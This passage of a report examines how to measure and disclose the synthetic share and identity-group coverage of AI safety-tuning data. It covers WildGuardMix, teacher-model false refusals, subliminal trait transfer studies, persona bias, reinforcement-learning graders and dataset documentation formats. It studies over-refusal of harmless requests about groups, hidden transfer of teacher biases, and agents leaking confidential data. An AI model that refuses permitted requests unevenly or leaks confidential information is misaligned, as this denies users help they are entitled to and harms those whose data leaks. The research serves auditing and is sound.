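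Counting altered text as synthetic can change the synthetic share as much as the choice of unit does. If software had translated 3,000 of the 7,000 human-written requests, counting the translations as synthetic would double the synthetic share of requests from 30% to 60%. Counting labels can change the share even more. If a classifier labeled every example, and one synthetic part makes an example synthetic, the dataset is 100% synthetic even though people wrote most of the requests.

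Real datasets show similar gaps. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) compares the original tuning data for OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a set that the researchers got a model to generate. Each set has about 930,000 examples, but the original has 1.3 billion tokens and the generated set has 850 million. If a developer combined them, the generated set would supply half the examples but only 40% of the tokens. Model-written text isn't always longer, so readers can't guess the token share from the example share.

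The tuning data in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) shows how sampling weights affect the synthetic share. The researchers used 300,000 requests from real users in WildChat and 183,000 safety requests from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which are largely or wholly synthetic. Synthetic requests make up at most 38% of the combined pools but at most about 10% of the requests used in training, because the researchers sampled WildChat and safety requests in a ratio of 90 to 10. A Qwen model wrote all the replies, so the synthetic share of replies is 100% both in the pools and in training.

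### The make-up of WildGuardMix

WildGuardMix, the source of the templates in Khorramrouz and Levy's test, is one of the better documented safety datasets. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built it to train a filter that detects harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. *WildGuard*, their paper, gives a count for each source in the 86,759-item training portion.

| Who wrote the request | Items | Share |
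|---|---|---|
| Models, in most cases | 75,380 | 87% |
| Annotators, for earlier safety datasets | 9,491 | 11% |
| Users in real chatbot conversations | 1,888 | 2% |

Khorramrouz and Levy swap the last two shares, giving 11% from real use and 2% from annotators, but the counts show that annotators supplied the larger share. The error overstates real use fivefold, which matters to anyone who takes the dataset as evidence of how people talk to chatbots.

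The 87% figure is the synthetic share of the requests alone. Only 37,976 of the items include a reply, and models wrote all of those replies. The labels came from automated tools or from the instructions used to generate the text. For example, GPT-4 labeled the annotators' requests, and OpenAI's moderation tool labeled the requests from real conversations. If the share is calculated from the labels instead, the training data are essentially 100% synthetic.

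Even the 87% depends on what is counted. Rao and colleagues paired 17,821 of the synthetic requests with both a refusal and a compliant reply, so each of these requests appears twice. Counting each request once would lower the synthetic share to about 83%, assuming the requests without replies don't repeat the others.

Datasets differ in which parts come from people and which come from models. In the Helpful and Harmless data, crowdworkers wrote requests and judged models' replies. In the test portion of WildGuardMix, three people labeled each machine-written exchange. In the IBM process that Baracaldo and colleagues describe, people supply only the policy and some sample requests.

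| Dataset | Synthetic requests | Synthetic replies | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| WildGuardMix, training portion | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| WildGuardMix, test portion | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Output of IBM's process | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer could truthfully call any of these datasets "100% synthetic" by choosing which column to report. But people decided what was harmful in two of them and models decided in the other two, which could well affect how a model trained on them treats identity groups.

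### What a teacher model can pass on

A model that learns to imitate a teacher's replies also learns to refuse what the teacher refused, including harmless requests. Rao and colleagues found that the models they used to write replies often refused harmless requests that looked sensitive. They fixed this by adding a sentence that described the request as "nuanced but not harmful" and asked the model to comply. For one group of examples, they needed replies that carried out harmful requests, and they used other models for these because GPT-4 refused too readily.

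Deleting a teacher's false refusals only partly solves the problem. Suppose a teacher gets 1,000 harmless requests about each of two groups and refuses 200 about group A and 20 about group B. Keeping the refusals teaches the student to refuse harmless requests about A more often than those about B, but deleting them leaves 800 answered requests about A and 980 about B. The deleted requests are also the ones the teacher was worst at telling from attacks, so they are probably the most useful for teaching the student the difference. It would be better to have a person or another model answer them.

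A teacher model may also determine which groups the data cover. One of the instructions used to create WildGuardMix was for GPT-4 to invent a question about "a group that is subject to discrimination", without naming any. If GPT-4 responds with Black people more often than disabled people, the data will have the same imbalance. For the harmful requests, the researchers listed narrow topics by hand, such as body shaming and discrimination over immigrant status, and gave them to GPT-4. These topics narrowed what GPT-4 could write about but didn't specify which immigrants.

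Phrasing can also be narrow, because a model given the same instruction thousands of times tends to repeat itself. Rao and colleagues and Baracaldo and colleagues ran software that removes requests with too many words in common. IBM's sample configuration sets the similarity threshold to its maximum of 1.0, which would presumably remove only requests with identical wording. A stricter setting would still compare only wording, so a thousand requests for an article calling some group lazy could pass if they were worded differently enough. A model trained on them might not recognize the same insult in a joke or a question.

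#### Traits that are not visible in the text

Anyone who reads enough of the data can find these habits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a teacher model can also pass on a trait through text that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and tested its limits in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In one version, researchers tell the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs containing anything besides numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats more often than it did before training.

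Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they tuned through OpenAI's service, but less consistently in open models. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. They used LoRA, a form of tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect was usually strongest when the addition was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

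The effect also depended on context. In one test, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure reached 50.4% when the researchers used Qwen's standard system prompt in both training and testing. When they removed the prompt for testing, the figure never exceeded 13.1%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

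The conclusion that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA is convincing for the open models the researchers tested. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its tuning service works, so they couldn't examine the cases where the effect was strongest. They also measured favourite animals, trees and bands rather than refusals, so their results don't show whether a teacher model could pass on a tendency to refuse requests about Mexicans through examples that never mention Mexicans. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student, since the original effect nearly vanished when Qwen was trained on GPT-4o's output.

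Other traits are harder to remove. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a teacher model's bias in favour of a country or public figure could survive filtering and paraphrasing and pass to unrelated models. Dixit (2026) found in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* that deleting every harmful action from synthetic records of AI agents at work barely changed how often a model trained on them leaked confidential information. The rate was 4.6% before training, 24.9% after training on the full records, and 24.6% after training on the records with harmful actions deleted.

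#### Whom personas represent

To get more varied requests, a developer can give the writing model a persona, a short profile of an imagined user such as "I am a woman. I have 2 kids." The requests then depend on which personas the developer uses. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies from 2023 to early 2025 that used personas with language models. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. The most common target, in 43% of the studies, was a "general population" not divided into groups.

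The studies also covered some traits much more often than others:

| Trait | Studies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Gender | 25 |
| Age | 19 |
| Race or ethnicity | 17 |
| Religion | 12 |
| Disability | 5 |
| Sexual orientation | 3 |

About half of the studies (30) mentioned no such traits in their main text. Most of the 63 used personas to personalize or test models, so the review is only indirect evidence about safety training data. But a developer who borrowed personas from this research would probably get few disabled or gay personas. The shortage of disabled personas matters because MiJaBench found that models protect disabled people less well than most other groups.

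Adding the missing traits may not be enough. A model given only the words "a blind user" may write mostly about blindness, so the data would lack the ordinary requests that real blind users also make, such as questions about recipes and tax returns. Batzner and colleagues recommend basing personas on data about real people and stating the task and the population they are meant to represent. For safety data, the developer could also publish the full set of personas and the number of requests written with each.

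### Why developers use synthetic data anyway

Data collected from people is often worse than synthetic data for covering identity groups, because real conversations contain few requests about small groups and hate-speech collections contain mostly attacks. A developer can have a model write 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests about every group on a list, including groups that hardly appear in collected data. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) describes this as a change in what makes data good. A dataset that represents the world accurately has few examples of rare cases, but a model may need as many of those as of common ones. Developers therefore judge synthetic data by how well the trained model performs, and by that standard an unrealistic balance between groups can be an advantage.

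Synthetic data also spares people from writing abuse, such as hundreds of insults about their own religion. It spares them from reading most of it too, although someone should still read a sample. Generating the data takes little compute. The 483,000 replies in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* took about 160 GPU-hours.

The third advantage is that a model can follow a policy that no existing dataset reflects. Baracaldo and colleagues couldn't find good public data for some risks, and one public dataset they looked at had fewer than ten examples on child safety. Their process turns each rule directly into data, using what a reply may not contain to write the harmful requests and what it may contain to write the refusals. People can review the rules before any model writes an example. At IBM, five specialists in law, security and AI discussed 102 draft policies, and a sixth person with authority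 in the company decided which to approve. They ended up with 80, mostly by merging duplicates.

The main risk, as Baracaldo and colleagues warn, is false refusal. Models asked to write attacks often write harmless requests instead, and any that get past the classifier are paired with refusals. The researchers report that the classifier filtered out harmless requests that resembled malicious ones, but give no counts and no false refusal rates for the models they trained.

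Suppose the generator mistakenly writes 200 harmless requests about each of two groups. If the classifier wrongly passes 5% of the requests about group A and 25% of those about group B, the training data will include 10 false refusals about A and 50 about B. The policy treats both groups alike, so reading it would not reveal the problem.

Data can also become unbalanced while it is being produced. For some risks, the open models that Baracaldo and colleagues tried could not easily write malicious requests. In those cases, an earlier version of their process, which didn't use policies, produced harmless requests without any warning. In the newer version, the classifier rejects them, so the shortage is easier to notice. The invented figures below show how ordering the same number of examples for two groups can produce unequal data.

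| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the developer ordered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests the model wrote | 980 | 700 |
| Requests the classifier kept | 900 | 450 |
| Examples left after a check of the replies | 880 | 430 |

If a developer reported only the first row, the data would look balanced when they aren't. Reporting all four rows shows where the examples about group B were lost, and so whether to change the generator or the classifier.

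### What to report with the percentage

The most useful addition is the name and version of each model that wrote or judged something. Readers can then test the teacher for uneven refusals themselves. Dixit found that the choice of teacher made a measurable difference even with the same instructions and tasks. Models trained on harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked confidential information in 15.5% of tests, compared with 11.0% for records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap is modest, comes from one student model and was measured in tests that did not involve identity groups, but it shows that "written by a language model" is too vague a description.

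Rao and colleagues set a good example by naming the eight smaller models that wrote most of the replies, as well as GPT-4, and by printing the instructions. Readers can see from the instructions that GPT-4 chose the groups in some examples. If a policy guided the writing, the developer should publish it with its version number, because the dataset may still be in use after the policy changes. IBM records which policy version was used to produce which data, partly because the auditors who certified its development process required versioning.

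Readers also need to know about any information the teacher was given that the student doesn't get. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the teacher received each request with a tag naming its category of harm, to help it recognize disguised attacks. If a tag wrongly marked a question about Islam as hateful, the teacher might refuse to answer. The student would then train on the question and the refusal without the tag that explained the refusal.

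For each filter, the developer should give the model, the threshold and the number of examples it removed, by group where possible. It should describe human review in the same detail, because "humans checked the data" could mean that someone read every example or glanced at ten. Rao and colleagues report that people labeled a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of labels for harmful requests, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful replies. That sample is large enough to judge the labels overall but not for each group, since even if every item had named one of Khorramrouz and Levy's 41 groups, there would have been an average of about 12 items per group. Offenhuber notes that machine-labeled datasets are often too large for anyone to verify in detail, so a developer concerned about uneven refusals should draw a separate sample for each group.

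Data left over from abandoned experiments also belongs in the disclosure. The replies in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* contain three planted facts about the model's identity, including that its name is Cato. The researchers dropped the check these facts were meant for but left the facts in the released data. Because the paper discloses this, other developers can remove the facts before training so that their models don't give their name as Cato.

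Finally, the developer can calculate the synthetic share separately for each identity group and outcome. If 80% of all replies are synthetic, the share might be 98% for requests about Mexicans and 40% for requests about the French. The model would then have learned to answer requests about Mexicans almost entirely from a teacher model, but requests about the French mostly from people. That would be a good reason to test the teacher model first.

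### When there is no fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of report because the model writes new replies throughout training. Suppose a developer has 5,000 requests and the model attempts each one eight times in each of three passes. The model then writes all 120,000 replies. The synthetic share by replies is 100%, as it would be for any other developer using the same method, so readers learn nothing from the figure.

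But leaving out this stage could omit much of what shaped the model's refusals. *Olmo 3* reports safety scores for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage. The first row below shows how often the model replied safely to harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards. The second shows how often it replied appropriately to harmless requests in the same style.

| | After supervised tuning | After preference training | Final model, 3.0 | Final model, 3.1 |
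|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 17.6% | 17.5% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Harmless requests | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 92.3% |

This model goes through reinforcement learning after preference training, and nearly all of the change appears in the last two columns. The scores alone don't show what caused the change. Still, counting every example in the supervised and preference data would have given little reason to expect version 3.1 to handle harmful requests so much better and harmless ones somewhat worse.

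The requests form a fixed list, so the developer can report their sources, their synthetic share and the groups they name, as with any other data. The number of attempts and passes gives each request's weight. The grader needs its own entry, with its model and version, the policy it applies, and the synthetic share of its training data. If people made the comparisons in that data, their judgments still influence a stage in which no person wrote a reply.

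Training can be unequal even when the data contains the same number of requests about each group. Some methods have the model attempt each request several times and score each attempt relative to the others, so a request has no effect when all its attempts get the same score. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests about Mexicans and 1,000 about the French, and the model attempts each one eight times. At the start of training, it refuses in all eight attempts for 900 of the requests about Mexicans but for only 300 of those about the French. If every refusal gets the same score and the remaining requests get mixed scores, 100 requests about Mexicans affect the model and 700 about the French do. The developer can report how many requests about each group had mixed scores and how that number changed during training.

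It also helps to save a random sample of replies from the beginning, middle and end of training, with the grader's scores. Someone could then check whether the grader began to reward refusals of harmless requests about a particular group. The developer has to plan for this before training starts, because the model will not produce exactly the same replies again.

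## Writing the disclosure document

Once a developer has counted the groups, traced the sources and calculated the synthetic shares, it has to publish the results in a form readers can check. Researchers have designed several standard formats for documenting datasets and models, but most date from before models wrote much of the safety data. Each format leaves out something a reader would need to investigate why a model refuses more often for some groups than for others.

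### What the standard formats cover

| Format | Designed for | Sources | Synthetic share | Identity groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Text and speech by people | Yes | No | Writers and annotators |
| Datasheet | Datasets of any kind | Yes | No | People in the data, if the dataset identifies them |
| Data card | Datasets in large companies | Yes | No | Yes, in general terms |
| Model card | Trained models, mainly classifiers | Ideally | No | Yes, even for proprietary data |
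| System card | Whole AI products | No common rule | No common rule | No common rule |

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed data statements, modeled on how psychologists and medical researchers describe the people they study. A data statement explains why the curators chose the texts and gives the age, gender, ethnicity and native language of the people who wrote and annotated them. In safety data, the group that matters most is usually the one mentioned in a request. If a worker in Ohio writes an attack on Muslims, the statement has a field for the worker's background, but Muslims would appear only in a general field for topics.

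One of Bender and Friedman's worked examples describes about 19,000 tweets that researchers collected to study hate speech. The researchers gathered their first search terms from feminist Facebook groups and added others by intuition. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television show, and the racist tweets were mostly about Islam. A developer who wanted to turn these tweets into safety examples would learn that Muslims appear in them largely as targets. But the example doesn't include the number of harmless tweets about Muslims, so the developer couldn't tell how strongly the word "Muslim" would predict refusal.

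The latest version of the data statement format covers synthetic text. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, ask the creators of a wholly synthetic dataset to describe, if they can, the people whose writing trained the generator. Hardly anyone could do this when the generator is a commercial model trained on trillions of words from the web. The guide has no equivalent instruction for partly synthetic datasets, and it doesn't require creators to report what percentage of the data is synthetic.

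It also tells creators to document only their immediate sources. If dataset C came from B, and B came from A, the statement for C describes only B. This keeps statements short but can hide that several datasets contain the same posts. Onuoha and colleagues recommend disclosing the whole chain of sources, which is the better rule for safety data.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is modeled on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. Its questions range from why a dataset was created to how it will be maintained, and they cover sources well. One question covers subpopulations and their distribution in the data, but it comes after an instruction to skip the remaining questions in that part if the dataset doesn't relate to people. A developer who generated every request with models could decide that no real people are involved and skip the question,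 even if half the requests insult Mexicans. Microsoft's fillable template has the same instruction and question. Neither version has a question about the synthetic share.

Data cards cover more of what safety data needs. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, developed the format with 12 teams at a large technology company. Their template has 31 themes, including original sources, labelers' instructions, known skews, the representation of people, and differences between versions. The synthetic share isn't one of the themes, but their method for writing questions at three levels of detail suits it well:

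- Does the dataset contain text that a model wrote?
- Which parts did a model write, how many examples does that affect, and which model was it?
- Why did the developer choose that model, and how might the choice affect refusals?

Pushkarna and colleagues found that broad questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful. Questions about reasons were the hardest, because people had to explain decisions they had never written down, but the answers helped readers judge risks.

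Model cards describe a trained model and report its test results by group. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) wanted the cards to cover training data as fully as test data, but accepted that some training data is proprietary. For proprietary data, they still asked for "basic details about the distributions over groups in the data". Of the requirements in these formats, this is the closest to a table of identity groups for proprietary safety data.

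The paper's own example card, for the toxicity-scoring service Perspective, doesn't meet this standard. It describes the training data as proprietary and names Wikipedia and the New York Times among the sources, but doesn't give the distribution over groups. A method for doing so existed, since Dixon and colleagues had already published such figures for Wikipedia comments.

System cards describe a whole product, including the model and any filters around it. They have no common template. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that their sections, metrics and risk categories differ between companies, and that published cards contain little or no information about where the training data came from or how the developer cleaned it.

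None of these formats covers the details of machine generation well. In *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, Chang and Zhu (2026) say that a record of synthetic data should include the generator's version, the prompt, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), the filter results, and the exact set of examples used in each training run. They wrote this list while auditing a dataset of synthetic Japanese speech about handing over care, which failed their test. The records gave model names without dates, and a provider can reassign such a name to a newer model, so nobody could establish which version had written a given item. A developer that names only "GPT-4.1" as its teacher may have the same problem later.

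A datasheet is probably the best starting point for safety data, because its questions cover the dataset's whole history. The developer can add the synthetic share for each unit, a table of groups and outcomes, and Chang and Zhu's generator details. If a model wrote requests as invented users, the developer can also fill in Batzner and colleagues' persona checklist.

### What the most open developers release

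Some developers publish the data itself. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made all the training data for its OLMo 2 models freely available, including the data for tuning after general training. For Olmo 3, it released a 9.3-trillion-token general corpus and a separate suite of tuning data called Dolci (InfoQ, 2025).

*Olmo 3* names many of the sources of Dolci-Think-SFT, the supervised data for Ai2's reasoning models. The sources include OpenThoughts3, NVIDIA's Nemotron post-training data and Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2. Readers can use the published counts to calculate proportions, such as the share from the safety dataset CoCoNot. They can also test GPT-4.1, one of the teacher models, for uneven refusals.

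NVIDIA describes its process in more detail than most developers, including where its unsafe requests came from and how it produced the replies. Ai2 built its data partly on NVIDIA's, so a tendency of one of NVIDIA's teacher models could carry over to Olmo 3, although data collected for reasoning may contain few requests about identity groups.

Neither developer appears to have published a table of identity groups and outcomes for its safety data. Outsiders could make one for Olmo 3 by searching the CoCoNot examples for each group, reading the matches, and counting how many replies are refusals. For a skilled reader, having the data is better than having only a table, because they can check any count and redraw any category. But most readers won't do this, and those who do will use different search terms and get different totals. Ai2 could save them the work by publishing one table with the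 search terms used to make it.

A disclosure should also name the exact dataset version used for each model, even when all the versions are public. For example, Ai2's public listing includes Dolci-Think-SFT-Olmo-Hybrid, which has 2.93 million rows and belongs with models other than Olmo 3. Someone investigating a refusal by Olmo 3 could easily download it by mistake and count the wrong examples.

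### A filled example

The disclosure below is for an invented dataset of 10,000 examples. The files it mentions would hold the longer material.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Supervised tuning of a chat model in English and Swahili, to teach it to refuse attacks on people and answer ordinary questions about them. |
| Sources of requests | 60 paid workers in the United States wrote 1,700 (the busiest wrote 90). Software translated 800 of those into Swahili, and we kept both versions. A public hate-speech collection supplied 1,500 posts, which Teacher T reworded as requests. Users of our chatbot who agreed to share their logs wrote 2,000 between January and March 2026. Teacher T wrote 4,000 from version 1.3 of our policy. |
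| Languages | 9,200 requests in English and 800 in Swahili. Two native speakers checked 100 of the Swahili requests and corrected 9. |
| Annotators | 24 people aged 20 to 49: 9 in Kenya, 8 in India and 7 in the United States. Three people labeled each of 3,000 examples. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58 for English. We did not measure it for Swahili. We did not ask annotators about religion or disability. |
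| Synthetic share of requests | A model wrote 40%. People wrote 60%, of which software later altered 23 percentage points. |
| Synthetic share of replies | A model wrote 90% of replies, or 95% of reply tokens. People wrote the rest. |
| Synthetic share of labels | A classifier supplied 70% and people supplied 30%. |
| Use in training | The model saw every example twice. |
| Teacher model | Teacher T, snapshot of March 14, 2026, temperature 0.7. It wrote 10,200 replies, of which Classifier C, version 4, removed 1,200. File A contains the instructions. |
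| Known gaps | The data has only 40 attacks on disabled people and no insults that anyone first wrote in Swahili. Some harmless requests still have refusals, including 12 about Muslims. We have not counted dialects. |
| Unknown | Where the creators of the hate-speech collection found 300 of the 1,500 posts. |
| Withheld | The text of the chatbot logs, to protect users. |
| Version | 2.0, June 2, 2026. Used for Model M 2.0. |
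| Changes since 1.4 | We added 800 Swahili translations and 300 answered requests about 12 groups, and deleted 300 exact duplicates. The total rose from 9,200 to 10,000. |
| Responsible person | The safety data lead, who updates this document whenever we retune the model. |

The table of groups and outcomes belongs in the same document. In this table, an example that names groups in two rows counts in both, so the totals add up to 10,150.

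| Group named | Harmful: refused | Harmful: partly refused | Harmful: answered | Harmless: refused | Harmless: partly refused | Harmless: answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 420 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 145 | 600 |
| Jews | 310 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 170 | 500 |
| Christians | 60 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 230 | 300 |
| Mexicans | 280 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| French people | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
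| Disabled people | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 32 other groups (listed separately in File B) | 900 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| No group | 2,400 | 150 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 3,500 | 6,150 |

Readers can use these figures to decide what to test. Of the 600 examples that name Muslims, 432 (72%) get a full refusal, compared with 20% for French people and 44% across the whole table. A model trained on this data could therefore learn to refuse requests because they contain the word "Muslim", so a tester might start with harmless requests about Muslims. For disabled people, harmful compliance is the more likely problem, because the model has only 40 attacks on them to learn from, and in five of those the reply does what the attacker asked.

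Totals also expose mistakes. In the hate-speech example, Bender and Friedman describe 16 expert annotators, but their figures for social class add up to 14. Readers can see that two people are missing and ask why, which they couldn't do if the entry had said only that the experts came from a range of backgrounds.

A document like this is much easier to write while the work is going on. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend starting before data collection, because people forget the reasons for their decisions. They suggest a mock interview, in which someone from outside the project turns each field into a question for a team member. For a safety dataset, the outsider might ask why nobody asked annotators about disability. They also recommend publishing the document in the dataset's languages, so this one would need a Swahili version.

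### Weak entries and stronger ones

An entry is useful if it is specific enough for a reader to catch an error in it. The weak entries below are so vague that they would fit almost any dataset. The stronger versions describe other invented datasets.

| Weak entry | Stronger entry | How a reader could test it |
|---|---|---|
| "A mix of public, licensed and synthetic data." | "We took 5,000 requests from the training portion of WildGuardMix (File A lists them). We licensed 1,000 from Supplier S, which has not told us who wrote them. Teacher T wrote 4,000." | Look up the 5,000 requests in the public dataset and count the groups they name. |
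| "The data reflects a diverse range of communities." | "The data names 38 groups. It has 14 refused attacks on Deaf people, 3 answered questions about them and no other examples that name them. File B covers the other 37 groups and gives our search terms." | Send the model matched harmless requests about Deaf people and about groups with more answered questions, then compare refusal rates. |
| "We applied rigorous filters to remove low-quality replies." | "Classifier C, version 4, removed 180 of 600 replies to harmless requests about Muslims and 30 of 600 about Christians." | If the classifier is public, run it on replies that differ only in the group they name. |

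"Diverse" and "rigorous" are the developer's opinions of its own work. The stronger entry about filters reports that the classifier removed 30% of the replies about Muslims but only 5% of those about Christians. That difference suggests a fault in the classifier, which readers could not detect from the weak entry.

Outsiders can't fully test some of the stronger entries. The statement about Supplier S doesn't let readers examine the 1,000 requests, but it shows them which part of the data nobody can vouch for. They can then ask the supplier about it or look for other developers who bought from the same supplier.

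Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams write "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, although readers wanted to know whether the information was unknown or the company was withholding it. A developer can avoid this confusion by marking each blank field "none", "not measured", "unknown" or "withheld". For example, a zero for Deaf people should mean that someone looked for examples and found none. If nobody looked, the entry should be "not measured".

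Even a label like "unknown" may need an explanation. One team's data card for an image dataset showed that nearly 40% of the labels for people's apparent age were "unknown". Reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable and had to ask how the annotators had decided when to use the label.

### Reasons for holding fields back

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information, but those reasons rarely apply to a whole document. A developer can often publish a total when it can't publish the underlying text.

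#### Trade secrets

A competitor could save months of work by copying a developer's generation prompts, choice of teacher and mixing proportions. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may reveal proprietary information by accident. A developer can fairly withhold prompts that took a lot of work to write, and perhaps the exact proportions. But competition is a poor reason to withhold the table of groups and outcomes, because a competitor who learned that 420 examples contain refused attacks on Muslims would still have to write the examples. Mitchell and colleagues asked for group distributions specifically when the developer couldn't share the data.

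Deciding whether to name the teacher model is harder, because the name may reveal a commercial arrangement, but readers need it to test whether the teacher refuses prompts about some groups more often than others. A developer who withholds the name could at least publish the teacher's results on a paired test, with the number of prompts for each group.

#### Legal exposure

Naming a source may invite a legal claim from its owner, and a count of false refusals about Muslims could become evidence in a discrimination case. Gebru and colleagues list legal risk among the costs of datasheets, and their experience suggests that reporting facts without judging their legality can partly address it. Product teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped together. On the advice of outside lawyers, the researchers replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual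 ones. A developer can likewise report that its data pairs 12 harmless requests about Muslims with refusals, without deciding whether this breaks any law.

Disclosing the count is risky even in factual wording, because the facts themselves may be damaging. Withholding it doesn't remove the risk, since anyone who can send the model requests can measure its false refusals, and the developer might have to hand over the data in a lawsuit. The count also gives the developer a record of when it found the problem and what it did next, which could help or hurt its case depending on how promptly it acted.

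#### Help for attackers

An attacker might infer from a table showing only 40 attacks on disabled people that the model's protection is weak there. Pushkarna and colleagues recognize that too much openness can make an AI system vulnerable to hostile users. The danger here is limited because attackers can get better information from the model itself. An attacker could try a few dozen prompts in an afternoon, and Brito and colleagues have already published which groups 14 models protect least. Their retraining experiment also showed that a model can learn to resist attacks on a group missing from the training data, so counts are an unreliable guide to protection.

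Filter settings are more sensitive. If the classifier that filtered the training data also screens requests to the live product, publishing its name and threshold could let an attacker test versions of a request on their own computer until one passes. The developer could withhold the threshold and still publish how many examples the filter removed for each group. If a count reveals a serious gap, the developer could fix it before publishing the old and new counts together.

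#### Privacy

Annotators in a small group are easy to identify from their demographics. In the hate-speech example, one of the 16 experts is South Asian, and one is a native speaker of both Arabic and Danish. A colleague could probably name either person. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend reporting demographics for the whole dataset instead of for each person, and using ranges when the group is small. Bender and Friedman say a project can ask annotators for permission to publish their details.

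These precautions apply much less to the table of groups and outcomes, which counts the groups that requests mention. A cell showing three requests about Deaf people doesn't identify the people who wrote them. A developer can therefore publish small counts in this table while reporting its annotators in ranges. Chatbot logs are an exception, since users often describe themselves in their requests. If only two logged requests mention a very small community, the developer should merge them with requests from other sources before publishing the count.

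#### The spread of abusive text

Publishing thousands of hateful requests would expose more people to them, and someone could use them to train a model to write abuse. Publishing only counts avoids both problems. When Bender and Friedman had to list search terms that included slurs, they put the list in a footnote so that readers could choose whether to look. A developer could put its own search terms in a separate file with a warning. For sharing the examples, McMillan-Major and Bender suggest access agreements, and they want the documentation to be public whenever possible, even if the dataset isn't.

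Most developers could therefore publish the following as totals at little cost:

- examples from each type of source and in each language
- the synthetic share of requests, replies and labels
- outcomes for each identity group
- the number of annotators, with broad demographics and their agreement
- the number of examples that each filter removed, by group
- the number of examples whose origin is unknown

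These totals contain no abusive text, and they identify nobody if small annotator groups are reported as ranges. They carry some legal risk, but they reveal little that a competitor or an attacker could use. The main burden is the work of counting. Outside readers can check whether the totals add up, but they need access to the data to confirm that the totals match it.

### Keeping the document current

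The team that retunes the model should update the document, because it knows what changed. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend giving each field to the person best placed to fill it in. For example, the person who runs the annotation project could supply the agreement figures, and an engineer could supply the training weights. One named person should still be responsible for the whole document, and the company could require that person to approve the document before it releases a model.

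McMillan-Major and Bender want every new version of a dataset to have its own version of the data statement. That rule isn't enough for safety tuning, because a model can change while its data stays the same. For example, Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Think by continuing Olmo 3's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, with extra passes over the same dataset, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The model's safety scores changed sharply between the two versions, but a document updated only when the dataset changed would have had the same entries for both.

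The developer therefore needs to publish a new version of the document for every released model. If the data is unchanged, the developer can keep the counts and update the entry for how often training used each example. If the policy, grader or filter changed, those entries need updating too. Old versions should stay online, since some customers will still use the older models.

An outdated card can mislead readers about the current model. Mitchell and colleagues' results for Perspective show much less bias in the fifth version than in the first, so someone who relied on the first version's results while using the fifth would overestimate its bias. It is more dangerous when a new version treats groups less evenly than the old one did, because the outdated card can make it look fair.

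Readers can often spot an outdated document without seeing the data. The clearest sign is a model version newer than any the document mentions. Another is row counts that no longer add up to the total, perhaps because someone updated only the total. The public files may also contain a different number of examples than the document states, as Onuoha and colleagues found with one Hausa dataset.

Identical wording across several releases is a weaker sign, since some entries don't change. But Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template, and carried its errors into the new card. If the entry for changes is empty but a paired test shows that refusals about Mexicans have doubled since the last release, either the document is out of date or something outside the safety data has changed, and the developer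 should be able to say which.

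## What laws require and what developers publish

Datasheets and model cards are voluntary, but the European Union and California require developers to publish some information about their training data, and EU regulators can demand more in private. The table shows how much these rules would help someone investigating uneven refusals. It also includes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers score companies on what they disclose.

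| Rule | Does it cover safety tuning data? | What must developers disclose about synthetic data? | Must they disclose which groups appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Yes | Whether they made any, and which models generated it | Only demographic features of the training data as a whole, if readily available |
| EU documentation for authorities (not public) | Yes | Nothing specific, but they must describe where data came from | No, but they must describe any methods for detecting bias |
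| California's AB 2013 | Yes | Whether they used it | No |
| Transparency Index (voluntary) | Only if it is among a company's largest sources | The five largest sources and their purpose | No |

A developer could satisfy every row without ever counting how often a group appears in its safety data.

### The EU's public summary

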